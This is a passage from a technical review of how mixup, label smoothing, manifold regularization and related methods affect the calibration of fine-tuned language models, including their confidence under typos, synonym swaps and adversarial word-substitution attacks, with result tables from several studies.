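2. At each checkpoint, compute the *perplexity* of every response, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2.
3. Average the perplexity over the checkpoints and split the data into two equal halves. The low-perplexity half is "confident" and the other "unconfident".
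4. Start the main training run from a fresh copy of the pre-trained model. Fill each batch equally from both halves and pair the examples at random.
5. Mix the final hidden states $h_n$ and the one-hot token targets $y_n$ of each pair, position by position, up to the end of the shorter response:

$$\tilde h_n = \lambda h_n^{\text{conf}} + (1-\lambda)h_n^{\text{unconf}}, \qquad \tilde y_n = \lambda y_n^{\text{conf}} + (1-\lambda)y_n^{\text{unconf}}$$

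6. Add the cross-entropy on these mixtures to the ordinary loss, with a weight of 0.2.

The weight $\lambda$ comes from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, so the larger share of a mixed label averages 0.82. The mixtures have a limited influence on training, however. Two responses of 100 tokens each supply 200 ordinary terms and 100 mixed terms, and the mixed terms carry 9% of the total weight. For responses of 20 and 200 tokens, the figure is below 2%. (These figures assume that the code sums over tokens, as the paper's formula does.)

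As with senMixup, mixing the final vectors just averages the logits. Suppose the first hidden state favours "went" over "Leaf" by a margin $M$ and the second favours "Leaf" by the same margin. Leaving the other tokens aside, the mixture fits its label when

$$(2\lambda - 1)M = \log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda = 0.8$, this gives $M = 2.3$, which makes "went" ten times as probable as "Leaf". The ordinary loss would push the margin much higher, so the added loss counteracts extreme confidence. But it does so by comparing "went" with a random word from another text. The model's real uncertainty is between "went" and plausible alternatives such as "goes" or "walked", and the mixed label contains no information about those.

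SFTMix also uses "confidence" in an unusual sense, to mean the probability the model assigns to the response in the dataset, whether or not that response is correct. Xiao and colleagues looked at the 50 most and 50 least confident examples in Alpaca-52K, a set of 52,000 instructions. The most confident were mainly grammar corrections. Of the least confident, 56% asked for something creative, such as a name for a website, and the other 44% were noisy or had no answer. A good model should give any particular website name a low probability, because many names would do. The unconfident half contains both open-ended requests and bad data, much as the low-AUM half in Park and Caragea's method contains both hard texts and mislabelled ones.

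### Better answers without a calibration test

Xiao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, and used GPT-4 to judge the results. The table shows each score with ordinary training and then with SFTMix. MT-Bench scores are out of 10, and AlpacaEval 2 scores are the percentage of comparisons a model wins against a reference, adjusted for answer length.

| Training data | Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 |
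|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-52K | Llama | 4.36 → 4.58 | 8.7 → 10.3 |
| Alpaca-52K | Mistral | 4.62 → 4.91 | 9.2 → 9.5 |
| Alpaca-52K | Qwen | 6.19 → 6.52 | 14.0 → 15.0 |
| UltraChat-200K | Llama | 5.60 → 5.81 | 8.5 → 9.4 |
| UltraChat-200K | Mistral | 5.23 → 5.43 | 7.8 → 8.8 |
| Tulu3-939K | Llama | 5.61 → 6.00 | 12.1 → 13.1 |
| Tulu3-939K | Mistral | 4.97 → 5.35 | 11.2 → 11.9 |

SFTMix modestly improves every score. People who compared answers from the two Llama models trained on Alpaca preferred SFTMix in 42.5% of 200 judgments and ordinary training in 26.5%. When the training data were medical instructions, SFTMix raised average accuracy on four sets of medical questions from 60.7% to 62.1% for Llama and from 54.3% to 56.0% for Mistral.

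The gains depend on the settings, which Xiao and colleagues chose by comparing scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, the same benchmarks they used to measure the gains. When they trained Llama on UltraChat, three of the five values they tried for the Beta parameter gave a lower MT-Bench score than ordinary training, as did three of the five values for the weight of the added loss. The gains also depend on which examples are mixed. When they replaced half of the Alpaca responses with better ones from GPT-4 and mixed good responses with poor ones, the MT-Bench score fell from 5.54 to 5.45. The model was about equally confident on both kinds of response, so this split did not pair confident with unconfident examples.

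SFTMix needs an extra fine-tuning run to sort the data, but a smaller reference model can do the sorting. With Gemma 2B as the reference model, Llama scored 4.56 on MT-Bench, almost the same as the 4.58 it scored with a Llama reference model.

The method also works with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a way to fine-tune that uses fewer computing resources. LoRA freezes the model's weight matrices and learns a correction to some of them, expressed as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. With LoRA, SFTMix raised Llama's MT-Bench score from 4.35 to 4.57, about the same gain as with full fine-tuning.

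None of these experiments measures calibration. Xiao and colleagues report that SFTMix reduced the standard deviation of Llama's perplexity-based confidence scores on the training responses by 7%, but a narrower spread could go with better or worse calibration. The higher accuracy on medical questions doesn't show better calibration either, since a model can become more accurate and more overconfident at the same time. These questions have known answers, so Xiao and colleagues could have computed ECE on them, but they report only accuracy.

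### Instruction tuning and overconfidence

The missing calibration test matters because instruction tuning tends to cause overconfidence. Huang and colleagues compared several open models before and after instruction tuning on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The tuned versions were visibly more overconfident, even though their developers had used different instruction data.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found the same in newer models and separated the effect of tuning from that of the chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. The table gives the models' ECE on MMLU in percent. This ECE uses the probabilities of all four options, so the values aren't comparable with ECEs based only on the top answer.

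| Model | Before tuning | After tuning, plain prompt | After tuning, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Calibration deteriorated even though accuracy rose in all six models. The chat format added to the calibration error, but tuning caused most of it.

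Huang and colleagues explain the deterioration with an earlier theorem that puts an upper limit on the error on new data. The limit rises when the features a model computes become more alike, which is known to happen during fine-tuning. Because the theorem gives only an upper limit, it explains why calibration could get worse but doesn't prove that it must.

### Label smoothing with a large vocabulary

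Huang and colleagues then added label smoothing with a smoothing factor of 0.1 to instruction tuning. They fine-tuned three models on three instruction datasets and tested each on MMLU, HellaSWAG and ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Smoothing lowered ECE in all 27 comparisons and changed accuracy by at most 1.1 points. Two models have identical HellaSWAG results after training on Alpaca, which is probably a misprint. After training on Tulu 3 data, ECE on MMLU fell from 9.6% to 2.8% for Mistral 7B, from 5.0% to 1.2% for Llama 3 8B and from 34.1% to 2.0% for Gemma 2 2B.

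In a separate comparison of Llama 3 models, smoothing improved the calibration of the version with 8 billion weights but did much less for those with 3 billion and 1 billion. Huang and colleagues blame the combination of a large vocabulary with short hidden vectors. A vector with $D$ entries of limited size has limited length, and so do the logits computed from it. Let $R$ be the greatest possible length of the logit vector, which grows with $\sqrt{D}$. Their argument implies that with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, no token can have a probability above about

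$$p_{\max} = \frac{1}{1 + (V-1)e^{-R}}.$$

For 256,000 tokens and $R = 10$, the limit is 8%. Doubling $D$ raises $R$ to 14.1 and the limit to 84%. With $R = 10$ and only 32,000 tokens, the limit is 41%. Label smoothing only lowers confidence, so it doesn't help a model that can't become overconfident.

The mathematics is sound, but it probably doesn't explain the results. On a multiple-choice test, a program often compares only the logits of the four letters. At $R = 10$, the gap between one letter's logit and the other three can still reach 11.5, enough for near certainty among the four. Gemma 2 2B also has a very large vocabulary and short hidden vectors, yet in these experiments it had by far the highest ECE on MMLU, and smoothing helped it most. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a cap that Gemma 2 applies to its logits, but a cap can only shrink logits, which should make overconfidence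 less likely. In the results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the smaller model of each family was worse calibrated after tuning, although those models had different post-training.

Token-level mixup concentrates the softened part of the label on far fewer tokens than label smoothing does. When label smoothing spreads 0.1 of the probability over a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, each wrong token gets less than one millionth, whereas the mixed target for "went" gives "Leaf" a probability of 0.3. Huang and colleagues did not test mixup, so their results can't show whether this difference helps or harms calibration.

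### A direct comparison on multiple-choice questions

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how mixup affects the calibration of larger language models in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with LoRA on three sets of science questions: ARC-Challenge (1,119 training questions), ARC-Easy (2,251) and SciQ (11,679). They used a fourth set, CommonsenseQA, only for testing.

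The label is a single token, the letter of the correct option, so the task is a four-way classification. This is much closer to fine-tuning BERT than to generating a response, and it avoids the need to match positions and lengths in the output, but the prompts still differ in length. Xie and colleagues give the mixup parameter, α = 0.2, but not the layer at which they mixed the prompts or how they aligned them. They cite the method of Thulasidasan and colleagues, who mixed token embeddings in their text experiments. With four equally common letters, α = 0.2 leaves an average weight of 0.92 on the main letter, so it softens the labels slightly more than the label smoothing Xie and colleagues used, which had a share of 0.05.

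The comparison also includes MIT, the method of Wang and colleagues that mixes inputs but recovers separate outputs to compare with unmixed labels. Xie and colleagues' own method, *EUA-Cal*, starts from the observation that a model is often best calibrated early in fine-tuning. Over one run on SciQ, Llama 3's accuracy rose only from 93.0% to 93.4%, while its ECE rose from 2.8% to 6.3%. EUA-Cal therefore keeps a frozen copy of the early model, either the pre-trained model itself or a version after 5 to 15 training steps, and minimises

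$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y + a\,D_{\text{KL}}(p^{\text{early}}\,\|\,p) + b\,D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p).$$

Here $p^{\text{early}}$ is the early model's prediction for the question. To get $q$, the method averages the early model's hidden vectors for each correct letter and measures how close the question's vector is to each average. The weights $a$ and $b$ are between 0.1 and 0.3.

As in distillation, the loss is lowest when the model's prediction equals a weighted average, here of the label and the two early predictions. Suppose the label has weight 1 and each early prediction has weight 0.2. If the early predictions give the correct letter probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, its target probability is (1 + 0.12 + 0.10)/1.4 = 0.87. If they give it 0.98 and 0.95, the target is 0.99. The target is therefore softer for questions that were difficult for the early model, whereas mixup draws its weights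 at random.

The table gives ECE and accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Model and training | ARC-Challenge ECE | ARC-Challenge accuracy | ARC-Easy ECE | ARC-Easy accuracy | SciQ ECE | SciQ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, ordinary | 17.2 | 81.3 | 6.5 | 92.8 | 6.4 | 93.4 |
| Llama 3, label smoothing | 15.2 | 79.8 | 3.8 | 91.9 | 3.2 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3, mixup | 10.5 | 79.6 | 6.2 | 91.9 | 5.8 | 93.7 |
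| Llama 3, MIT | 6.5 | 81.3 | 5.9 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 94.7 |
| Llama 3, EUA-Cal | 3.6 | 80.9 | 1.7 | 92.7 | 2.2 | 93.9 |
| Llama 3.1, ordinary | 17.4 | 81.5 | 6.8 | 92.8 | 5.8 | 94.0 |
| Llama 3.1, label smoothing | 14.3 | 80.7 | 3.0 | 92.6 | 1.8 | 94.4 |
| Llama 3.1, mixup | 12.8 | 80.2 | 6.1 | 92.2 | 4.5 | 95.0 |
| Llama 3.1, MIT | 7.9 | 80.6 | 5.8 | 92.7 | 4.6 | 94.8 |
| Llama 3.1, EUA-Cal | 3.8 | 82.4 | 3.4 | 92.4 | 1.9 | 94.1 |
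| Qwen3, ordinary | 8.1 | 91.5 | 2.4 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 96.3 |
| Qwen3, label smoothing | 3.5 | 91.8 | 3.9 | 97.4 | 2.8 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3, mixup | 4.4 | 92.1 | 1.3 | 97.5 | 2.9 | 96.6 |
| Qwen3, MIT | 3.7 | 92.9 | 1.6 | 98.0 | 2.6 | 97.1 |
| Qwen3, EUA-Cal | 2.0 | 91.7 | 1.3 | 97.5 | 1.6 | 96.8 |

Mixup lowers ECE in all nine comparisons with ordinary training. The effect is largest on ARC-Challenge, which has the fewest training questions, and small for both Llama models on ARC-Easy. This fits the BERT results, where ordinary mixup helped on Kong and colleagues' small datasets and mostly hurt on Park and Caragea's large ones. But ARC-Challenge is also the hardest of the three sets, so the amount of data may not be the reason the effect is largest there.

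MIT has a lower ECE than mixup in seven of the nine comparisons and is more accurate in eight. On ARC-Challenge, it lowers the ECE of both Llama models by a further four to five points. At least on this dataset, that supports Wang and colleagues' argument that mixed inputs work better without the soft labels.

Whether mixup beats label smoothing depends on how ECE is binned. With the usual equal-width bins, label smoothing has the lower ECE in six of nine comparisons. Xie and colleagues also report ECE with bins that each hold the same number of predictions, and mixup then has the lower ECE in six of nine. The choice of bins matters here because the models are right more than 90% of the time on most of these tests, so most confidences fall into the top few equal-width bins, where overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out. On SciQ, Llama 3.1 with label smoothing has an ECE of 1.8%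 with equal-width bins but 4.6% with equally filled ones.

EUA-Cal has the lowest or tied-lowest ECE of these five methods in seven of nine comparisons. Its lead is largest for Llama 3, and it remains when ECE is computed with equally filled bins. Llama 3's ECE on ARC-Challenge rose from 3.6% to 9.7% when Xie and colleagues used a late model instead of an early one as the anchor, which shows that the early predictions matter.

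The comparison somewhat favours EUA-Cal, because Xie and colleagues chose its weights and early model for each case but used one fixed setting each for mixup, MIT and label smoothing. They did not test temperature scaling on any of the language models. Ordinary fine-tuning left Llama 3 with 81.3% accuracy and an ECE of 17.2% on ARC-Challenge. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 98.5%. A single temperature can reduce such uniform overconfidence more easily than other kinds of calibration error.

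### New question sets

Xie and colleagues also trained Llama 3 on ARC-Easy and tested it on the other three sets without further training. CommonsenseQA differs most from the training data, since it asks about everyday situations and offers five options instead of four. The table gives ECE, with accuracy in brackets.

| Training method | ARC-Challenge | SciQ | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.3 (79.8) | 6.7 (92.4) | 25.4 (72.1) |
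| Label smoothing | 18.7 (76.2) | 5.0 (90.9) | 21.8 (72.2) |
| Mixup | 17.9 (78.5) | 6.1 (91.9) | 23.8 (71.1) |
| MIT | 16.8 (79.7) | 6.6 (91.6) | 21.8 (73.4) |
| EUA-Cal | 9.3 (77.6) | 2.5 (92.2) | 12.5 (73.1) |

Mixup hardly helps, lowering ECE by 0.4 to 1.6 points, and the model remains badly overconfident on CommonsenseQA. Training with mixup on ARC-Challenge itself had cut ECE on that set by almost seven points, so most of the benefit doesn't carry over from ARC-Easy. MIT does little better. EUA-Cal roughly halves ECE on all three sets but lowers accuracy on ARC-Challenge by two points.

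The result is less encouraging than Park and Caragea's, whose largest gains were on data from other domains. They chose which texts to mix, while Xie and colleagues used ordinary mixup. Nobody seems to have tested guided mixup on models of this size, so it's unclear whether the difference comes from the pairing, the models or the datasets.

### Soft targets without a second text

Several recent methods soften the training targets of language models without mixing in an unrelated example. *SoFT* (2026) takes its token targets from the model before fine-tuning, so they include likely alternatives that a random mixup partner can't supply. It raises the probability of the token in the training response to a minimum value and scales down the others in proportion. If that token is "went", its original probability is 0.2 and the minimum is 0.7, then the remaining 0.3 is shared among words such as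 "goes" and "walked" in proportion to their original probabilities.

*Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) softens the inputs instead, training on weighted averages of the true token embeddings and "soft tokens", which the model computes from the correct preceding text. Both come from the same position in the same text, so the method needs no padding or matching. The paper argues that training inputs must stay close to those used in pre-training, or the model will be out of distribution. Input mixup between two unrelated prompts is open to the same objection.

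*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) finds that a model's confidence rises fastest on examples whose content it already knows. It therefore applies label smoothing or a similar penalty only to those examples and uses the ordinary loss for new material. SFTMix also treats examples that are easy for the model as most at risk of overfitting, but it mixes them with harder ones instead of penalising them.

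Apart from the experiments by Xie and colleagues, few studies have tested how mixup affects the calibration of generative models. *MergeMix* (2025) mixes images, but not text, for language models that accept both, and measures ECE on four sets of visual questions. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered ECE, and adding mixed images together with a ranking loss could lower it further, though the ranking loss may account for some of that further gain.

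No published work appears to have tested mixup's effect on calibration in a frontier system. The largest language models with ECE results for mixed text have 8 billion parameters and answer with a single letter. SFTMix has been tested on longer responses, with models of up to 14 billion parameters, but only for answer quality.

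## Confidence under typos, word substitutions and adversarial edits

A calibrated model's confidence should fall by the same amount as its accuracy when texts are altered by typos, swapped words or paraphrasing. No published study appears to have measured whether mixup or manifold regularization helps a text model do this, so all the evidence is indirect.

Kong and colleagues tested models on out-of-distribution inputs, and Park and Caragea tested them on other domains, but neither group altered the test texts. *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023) covers synonym replacement and mixup as ways of producing training examples, but it measures calibration on in-distribution data.

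*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports the ECE of the confidence that large language models state in their answers, before and after attacks. None of these models used mixup. ECE was generally high even before the attacks. It rose in most cases for GPT-4o but could fall for Llama 3 70B, probably because Llama was already overconfident and the attacks lowered its stated confidence. A lower ECE after an attack therefore does not prove that a model is robust to it.

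### Mixing original and adversarial texts

The closest experiment on mixup itself measured only accuracy. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, combined mixup with *adversarial examples*, here texts that a program has altered until the classifier gets them wrong. A text with 20 replaceable words and four synonyms for each has about 95 trillion possible versions, so training can include only a tiny fraction of them. Mixtures are meant to cover more of the space. The method, AMDA, works as follows:

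1. Fine-tune a model, attack it, and collect altered training texts that change its prediction. Keep their original labels.
2. Add these texts to the training set.
3. Draw random pairs from the enlarged set. A pair can contain two original texts, two altered ones, or one of each.
4. Mix the hidden vectors and labels of each pair with TMix, or with a variant called SMix, which mixes only the classification token's vector.
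5. Train a new model on the ordinary loss for all unmixed texts plus the loss for the mixtures.

*Adapters Mixup* (2024) points out that mixing an original text with an altered one at a weight of 0 or 1 gives just one of the two texts, so ordinary adversarial training is a special case of mixup.

Si and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa against two attacks, PWWS and TextFooler, which replace words with synonyms chosen using the model's predictions. They ran the attacks separately on each trained model. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy under attack in percent.

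| Training method | SST-2, PWWS | SST-2, TextFooler | IMDB, PWWS | IMDB, TextFooler | AG News, PWWS | AG News, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 28.4 | 5.4 | 28.1 | 6.4 | 47.5 | 25.5 |
| Adversarial examples | 25.3 | 9.7 | 24.8 | 12.5 | 67.0 | 44.6 |
| TMix | 30.0 | 11.0 | 44.1 | 21.1 | 45.7 | 26.6 |
| SMix | 31.5 | 8.3 | 41.4 | 22.3 | 45.1 | 22.6 |
| AMDA with TMix | 36.7 | 13.8 | 50.4 | 51.8 | 69.7 | 56.3 |
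| AMDA with SMix | 41.9 | 16.8 | 55.1 | 49.2 | 70.0 | 51.3 |

Both versions of AMDA beat every other method in every column, and the same is true for BERT on SST-2 and IMDB. Accuracy on unaltered texts stays within 1.6 points of plain RoBERTa's. Mixup alone clearly helps on IMDB, a set of long film reviews, but not on AG News. Mixup's gains on SST-2 are mostly within the variation between runs, since plain RoBERTa scored between 25.5% and 32.1% under PWWS when Si and colleagues changed only the random seed.

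These accuracies limit the ECE but don't determine it. SST-2 and IMDB have two classes, so confidence can't fall below 50%. Plain RoBERTa has 6.4% accuracy on the IMDB reviews attacked by TextFooler, so its ECE there must be at least 43%. With AMDA and TMix, accuracy is 51.8%, and the ECE could be near zero if the model's confidence were about 52% on every attacked review, or 48% if its confidence were always 100%.

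AMDA's effect on confidence is hard to predict because one of its two losses raises confidence and the other tends to lower it. The ordinary loss keeps full labels on altered texts, which pushes confidence on them towards 1. The mixture loss softens labels only when the paired texts have different classes, and in a balanced two-class task half of random pairs have the same class.

### Confidence on attacked texts

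Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) measured confidence under attack, though without mixup, in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, to classify short film reviews as positive or negative, and attacked it with PWWS. They also tried two kinds of adversarial training. PGD trains on harmful shifts of the token embeddings, and ASCC trains on weighted averages of the embeddings for a word's synonyms.

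The table gives their results in percent. The gap is confidence minus accuracy on the attacked reviews, in percentage points. ECE must be at least this large if both averages cover the same reviews.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Confidence, original | Accuracy, attacked | Confidence, attacked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0 | 97.1 | 20.4 | 86.0 | 65.6 |
| PGD | 88.2 | 97.6 | 26.7 | 87.3 | 60.6 |
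| ASCC | 87.8 | 97.5 | 23.5 | 87.0 | 63.5 |
| Ordinary, very low temperature | 89.0 | 100.0 | 59.3 | 100.0 | 40.7 |
| Ordinary, very high temperature | 89.0 | 50.0 | 25.2 | 50.0 | 24.8 |

Under attack, the ordinary model's accuracy falls by 69 points, but its confidence falls by only 11. PGD and ASCC make the model slightly more accurate on attacked reviews without making it less confident. PGD shifts the embeddings in a similar way to off-manifold regularization, but it trains the model to keep the correct label, whereas Kong and colleagues train it to be less confident. We therefore can't infer from these results what the off-manifold term would do.

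Changing the temperature leaves every prediction the same, yet at the very low temperature the model classifies almost three times as many attacked reviews correctly. The attack selects edits based on how they change the probabilities, and probabilities that are all close to 100% provide little guidance. Raina and colleagues call the apparent gain an "illusion of robustness". When they rescaled the logits before searching for harmful edits, accuracy fell back to 20.5%.

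This illusion affects calibration scores too. Making the ordinary model more overconfident reduces its gap under attack from 65.6 to 40.7 points, but only because the attack fails more often. If the model stayed as confident on the edits found after rescaling, the gap would be almost 80 points.

Mixup also changes confidence, so it could benefit from the same effect. Si and colleagues didn't rescale the logits before attacking, so their results don't rule this out. But the effect probably explains little of AMDA's gain. Even forcing every confidence to 50% raised accuracy under PWWS by only five points, and mixup usually changes confidence much less than that.

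Training that improves real robustness can also worsen calibration. Raina and colleagues divided the logits by 200 during training, which makes the network produce much larger logits to compensate. This raised accuracy under the PWWS attack from 21.4% to 31.5%, even after they corrected for the illusion of robustness. But without a new temperature at test time, the larger logits make the model's confidence more extreme.

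### The size of an off-manifold step

Off-manifold samples might prepare a model for edited text if the shifts used in training resembled real edits. Kong and colleagues move each entry of the input embeddings by at most 0.001. A token embedding has 768 entries, so the Euclidean distance it moves is at most

$$0.001 \times \sqrt{768} \approx 0.028.$$

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, measured the average distance from BERT's word embeddings to their three nearest neighbours. It was 0.77 for the 100 most common words, 1.16 for words ranked between 500 and 5,000, and 1.30 for rarer ones. These distances between real words are 28 to 47 times the length of the off-manifold step.

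A word's nearest neighbours aren't always its synonyms, so these figures are only a rough guide to the size of a substitution. One could measure that size directly by taking pairs of original and edited texts and computing the distance between embeddings wherever one token replaces another. The embeddings should come from the same stage of the network as the training step. BERT rescales its input embeddings before the first layer, and Kong and colleagues don't say whether they shift the embeddings before or after this rescaling. If they shift them afterwards, the distances between words are probably larger and the step is even shorter by comparison.

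Typos are harder to compare because a misspelled word often splits into several tokens. This moves all the later words to new positions, so no single distance describes the change.

The off-manifold step shifts every token at once, but for a text of 150 tokens, the total distance is at most $0.001 \times \sqrt{115{,}200} = 0.34$, less than half the distance of a typical one-word substitution.

Distance alone understates the effect, however, because the step moves each entry in the direction that raises the loss. Suppose the loss is roughly linear and equally sensitive to all entries, changing by $c$ for each unit of movement. The largest possible increases are then

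$$\text{off-manifold step: } 0.001 \times 115{,}200 \times c \approx 115c,$$

$$\text{one-word swap: } 1.16 \times \sqrt{768} \times c \approx 32c.$$

The figure for the swap holds only if the new word lies exactly in the most harmful direction. If the direction were random, the change would typically be only about $1c$. Under these assumptions, the training step is shorter than a real edit but could harm the prediction more than a single substitution does.

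The off-manifold term trains the model to make less confident predictions after a tiny, coordinated shift of the whole text, while a real edit makes a large change in a few places. It isn't known whether this effect carries over to real edits.

### Do adversarial texts leave the manifold?

*Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Nguyen and Luu, 2022) tested whether adversarial texts leave the data manifold. Nguyen and Luu trained a generator to produce vectors resembling BERT's sentence vectors for real texts, and treated the set of vectors it could produce as an approximate manifold. To measure a new text's distance from this manifold, they generated several candidate vectors and took the distance to the closest one.

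One experiment compared three versions of film reviews from the IMDB test set: the originals, adversarial versions, and versions with the same share of words replaced by random synonyms. The adversarial reviews were clearly further from the manifold than the originals. The reviews with random synonyms were about as close to it as the originals, so replacing words isn't enough to push a text off the manifold.

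This result is less surprising than it seems, because the classifier predicts from the sentence vector. An attack can succeed only by moving that vector, whereas most random swaps barely move it. Comparing adversarial texts with random swaps that also changed the prediction would show whether adversarial texts in particular lie further from the manifold or whether misclassified texts in general do.

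Random and adversarial edits should affect a calibrated model's confidence differently. If random synonym swaps barely change accuracy, they should barely change confidence. Confidence should drop sharply on adversarial texts, because accuracy collapses there. A model that became less confident with distance from the manifold would behave correctly in both cases, which is an argument for off-manifold training.

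The off-manifold term uses shifted input embeddings rather than sentence vectors, and it pushes the model towards uniform predictions. But an attacked text still has a correct label. In Nguyen and Luu's tests, plain BERT classified 39% of news articles correctly under PWWS. The task has four classes, so uniform predictions would be underconfident there, at 25%.

Nguyen and Luu's defence replaces each sentence vector with the closest generated one before classification, rather than training the model to be unsure. This raised RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler attacks from 1.0% to 66.8% and left its accuracy on normal reviews almost unchanged. They report no calibration scores. Raina and colleagues list the defence among those that still need testing for an illusion of robustness. It draws its candidate vectors at random, which can also disrupt an attacker's search.

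The defence worked only with a generator that could produce several separate clusters. With a generator that produces a single connected region, RoBERTa's accuracy under another attack, BERT-Attack, fell from 51.6% to 2.9%. If real sentence vectors form separate clusters, mixing two vectors from different clusters can produce a point in the gap between them. Hidden-state mixup would then resemble off-manifold training, since it gives many of these points a label split between two classes.

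Mixup could reduce overconfidence on adversarial texts if their vectors landed in the gaps between classes. Raina and colleagues' results suggest that many land beyond those gaps. DeBERTa's wrong predictions on attacked reviews had an average confidence above 80%, so these reviews were usually well past the boundary between the classes. But a model trained with mixup might place them differently.

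*Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) uses the manifold view to detect attacks instead of correcting predictions. According to the paper, a detector only has to distinguish on-manifold texts from off-manifold ones. Such a detector could flag attacked texts even if the classifier is not calibrated on them.

### An analogy with damaged images

Image classifiers tend to become more overconfident as test images become more corrupted. Mixup lowers their confidence, and both Wen and colleagues and Bouniot and colleagues found that this often improves calibration on corrupted images. Wen and colleagues used a benchmark with 15 types of corruption at five levels of intensity.

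The same could happen with typos, but the analogy is weak. Mixup trains an image classifier on blended photographs, which look somewhat like damaged ones, whereas a blend of two token embeddings doesn't resemble a misspelled word. The image results are also more relevant to accidental errors than to attacks, because blur and noise aren't chosen to fool the model.

A model that is cautious on all inputs may also look well calibrated at only one level of corruption. Suppose its confidence stays at 85% however many typos the text contains. If typos reduce its accuracy from 95% to 85% and then to 65%, its calibration error falls from 10 percentage points to zero, then rises to 20.

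### An experiment that would answer the question

A direct test could use BERT and RoBERTa, for comparison with earlier work, and a language model of about 8 billion parameters. For each model, researchers would compare ordinary training, label smoothing, input mixup, hidden-state mixup, guided mixup and the on- and off-manifold terms, with at least five random seeds. Off-manifold training with random instead of harmful shifts would test whether the direction of the shift matters.

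Every model, including those trained with mixup, would need a temperature fitted on unaltered held-out texts. A second temperature, fitted on altered texts, would show how much temperature scaling could improve calibration if the type of alteration were known in advance.

The tests should cover typos, random synonym swaps, paraphrases and adversarial edits. For typos and synonyms, researchers could alter 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the words. People would have to check a sample of the results, because heavy editing can change the correct label. In Si and colleagues' experiments, PWWS replaced an average of 60% of the words when attacking one AMDA model on IMDB, and a review changed that much may no longer express the same opinion.

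All models can be tested on the same typos, random synonyms and paraphrases, which makes the comparison more precise, but adversarial edits have to be generated separately for each model. When Si and colleagues reused texts that had fooled one BERT model on SST-2, a second BERT trained with a different seed got 45.4% of them right. A fresh TextFooler attack on the second model reduced its accuracy to 3.5%. The attacks should also search with rescaled logits, as in Raina and colleagues' work, so that extreme confidence doesn't make a model seem more robust than it is.

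Tasks with four or more classes would be better than two-class tasks, where confidence can't fall below 50%. The test sets should contain several thousand texts. Si and colleagues used 488 IMDB reviews, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 2.3 points. With 5,000 texts, the standard error would be 0.7 points.

The most informative result would be a plot of average confidence against accuracy at each level of corruption, alongside ECE and the Brier score. Mixup would offer a benefit beyond temperature scaling if the model's confidence followed accuracy more closely across all the levels. If confidence merely started lower and fell no faster, a higher temperature could have the same effect.

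## How the gains compare with those of temperature scaling

Temperature scaling needs no retraining, so mixup and manifold regularization are worth the extra training only if they achieve something it can't. A fair comparison requires fitting a temperature to every model first. Bouniot and colleagues warn that the ranking of calibration methods can change after this step.

The table gives mean ECE in percent, calculated from the papers' results. Arrows point from the value before temperature scaling to the value after. The topics column averages the six settings of Kong and colleagues, who applied temperature scaling only to plain BERT. The next four columns come from Park and Caragea, who used SNLI, QQP and SWAG as in-domain data and MNLI, TwitterPPDB and HellaSWAG as out-of-domain data. The last column averages the three in-domain emotion datasets of Petre-Vlad and colleagues.

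| Training method | Topics, BERT | Familiar, BERT | Other domains, BERT | Familiar, RoBERTa | Other domains, RoBERTa | Emotions, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 9.2 → 5.0 | 2.6 → 1.0 | 9.4 → 7.9 | 2.0 → 0.8 | 8.4 → 6.8 | 6.8 → 2.6 |
| Input mixup | 5.6 | 8.0 → 2.9 | 14.0 → 4.3 | 4.9 → 2.4 | 11.6 → 5.0 | – |
| Hidden-state mixup | 6.5 | 5.6 → 3.0 | 11.6 → 5.1 | 4.2 → 3.5 | 10.9 → 6.6 | – |
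| On- and off-manifold | 3.5 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Guided mixup | – | 1.8 → 0.9 | 4.6 → 3.6 | 1.7 → 1.0 | 2.6 → 1.7 | 5.9 → 3.0 |

### Familiar data

On the topic datasets, temperature scaling removes 45% of plain BERT's calibration error. It beats input mixup in four of the six settings and hidden-state mixup in five. Label smoothing (4.7% average calibration error) and the entropy penalty (4.5%) do slightly better than temperature scaling, and the manifold method does better still.

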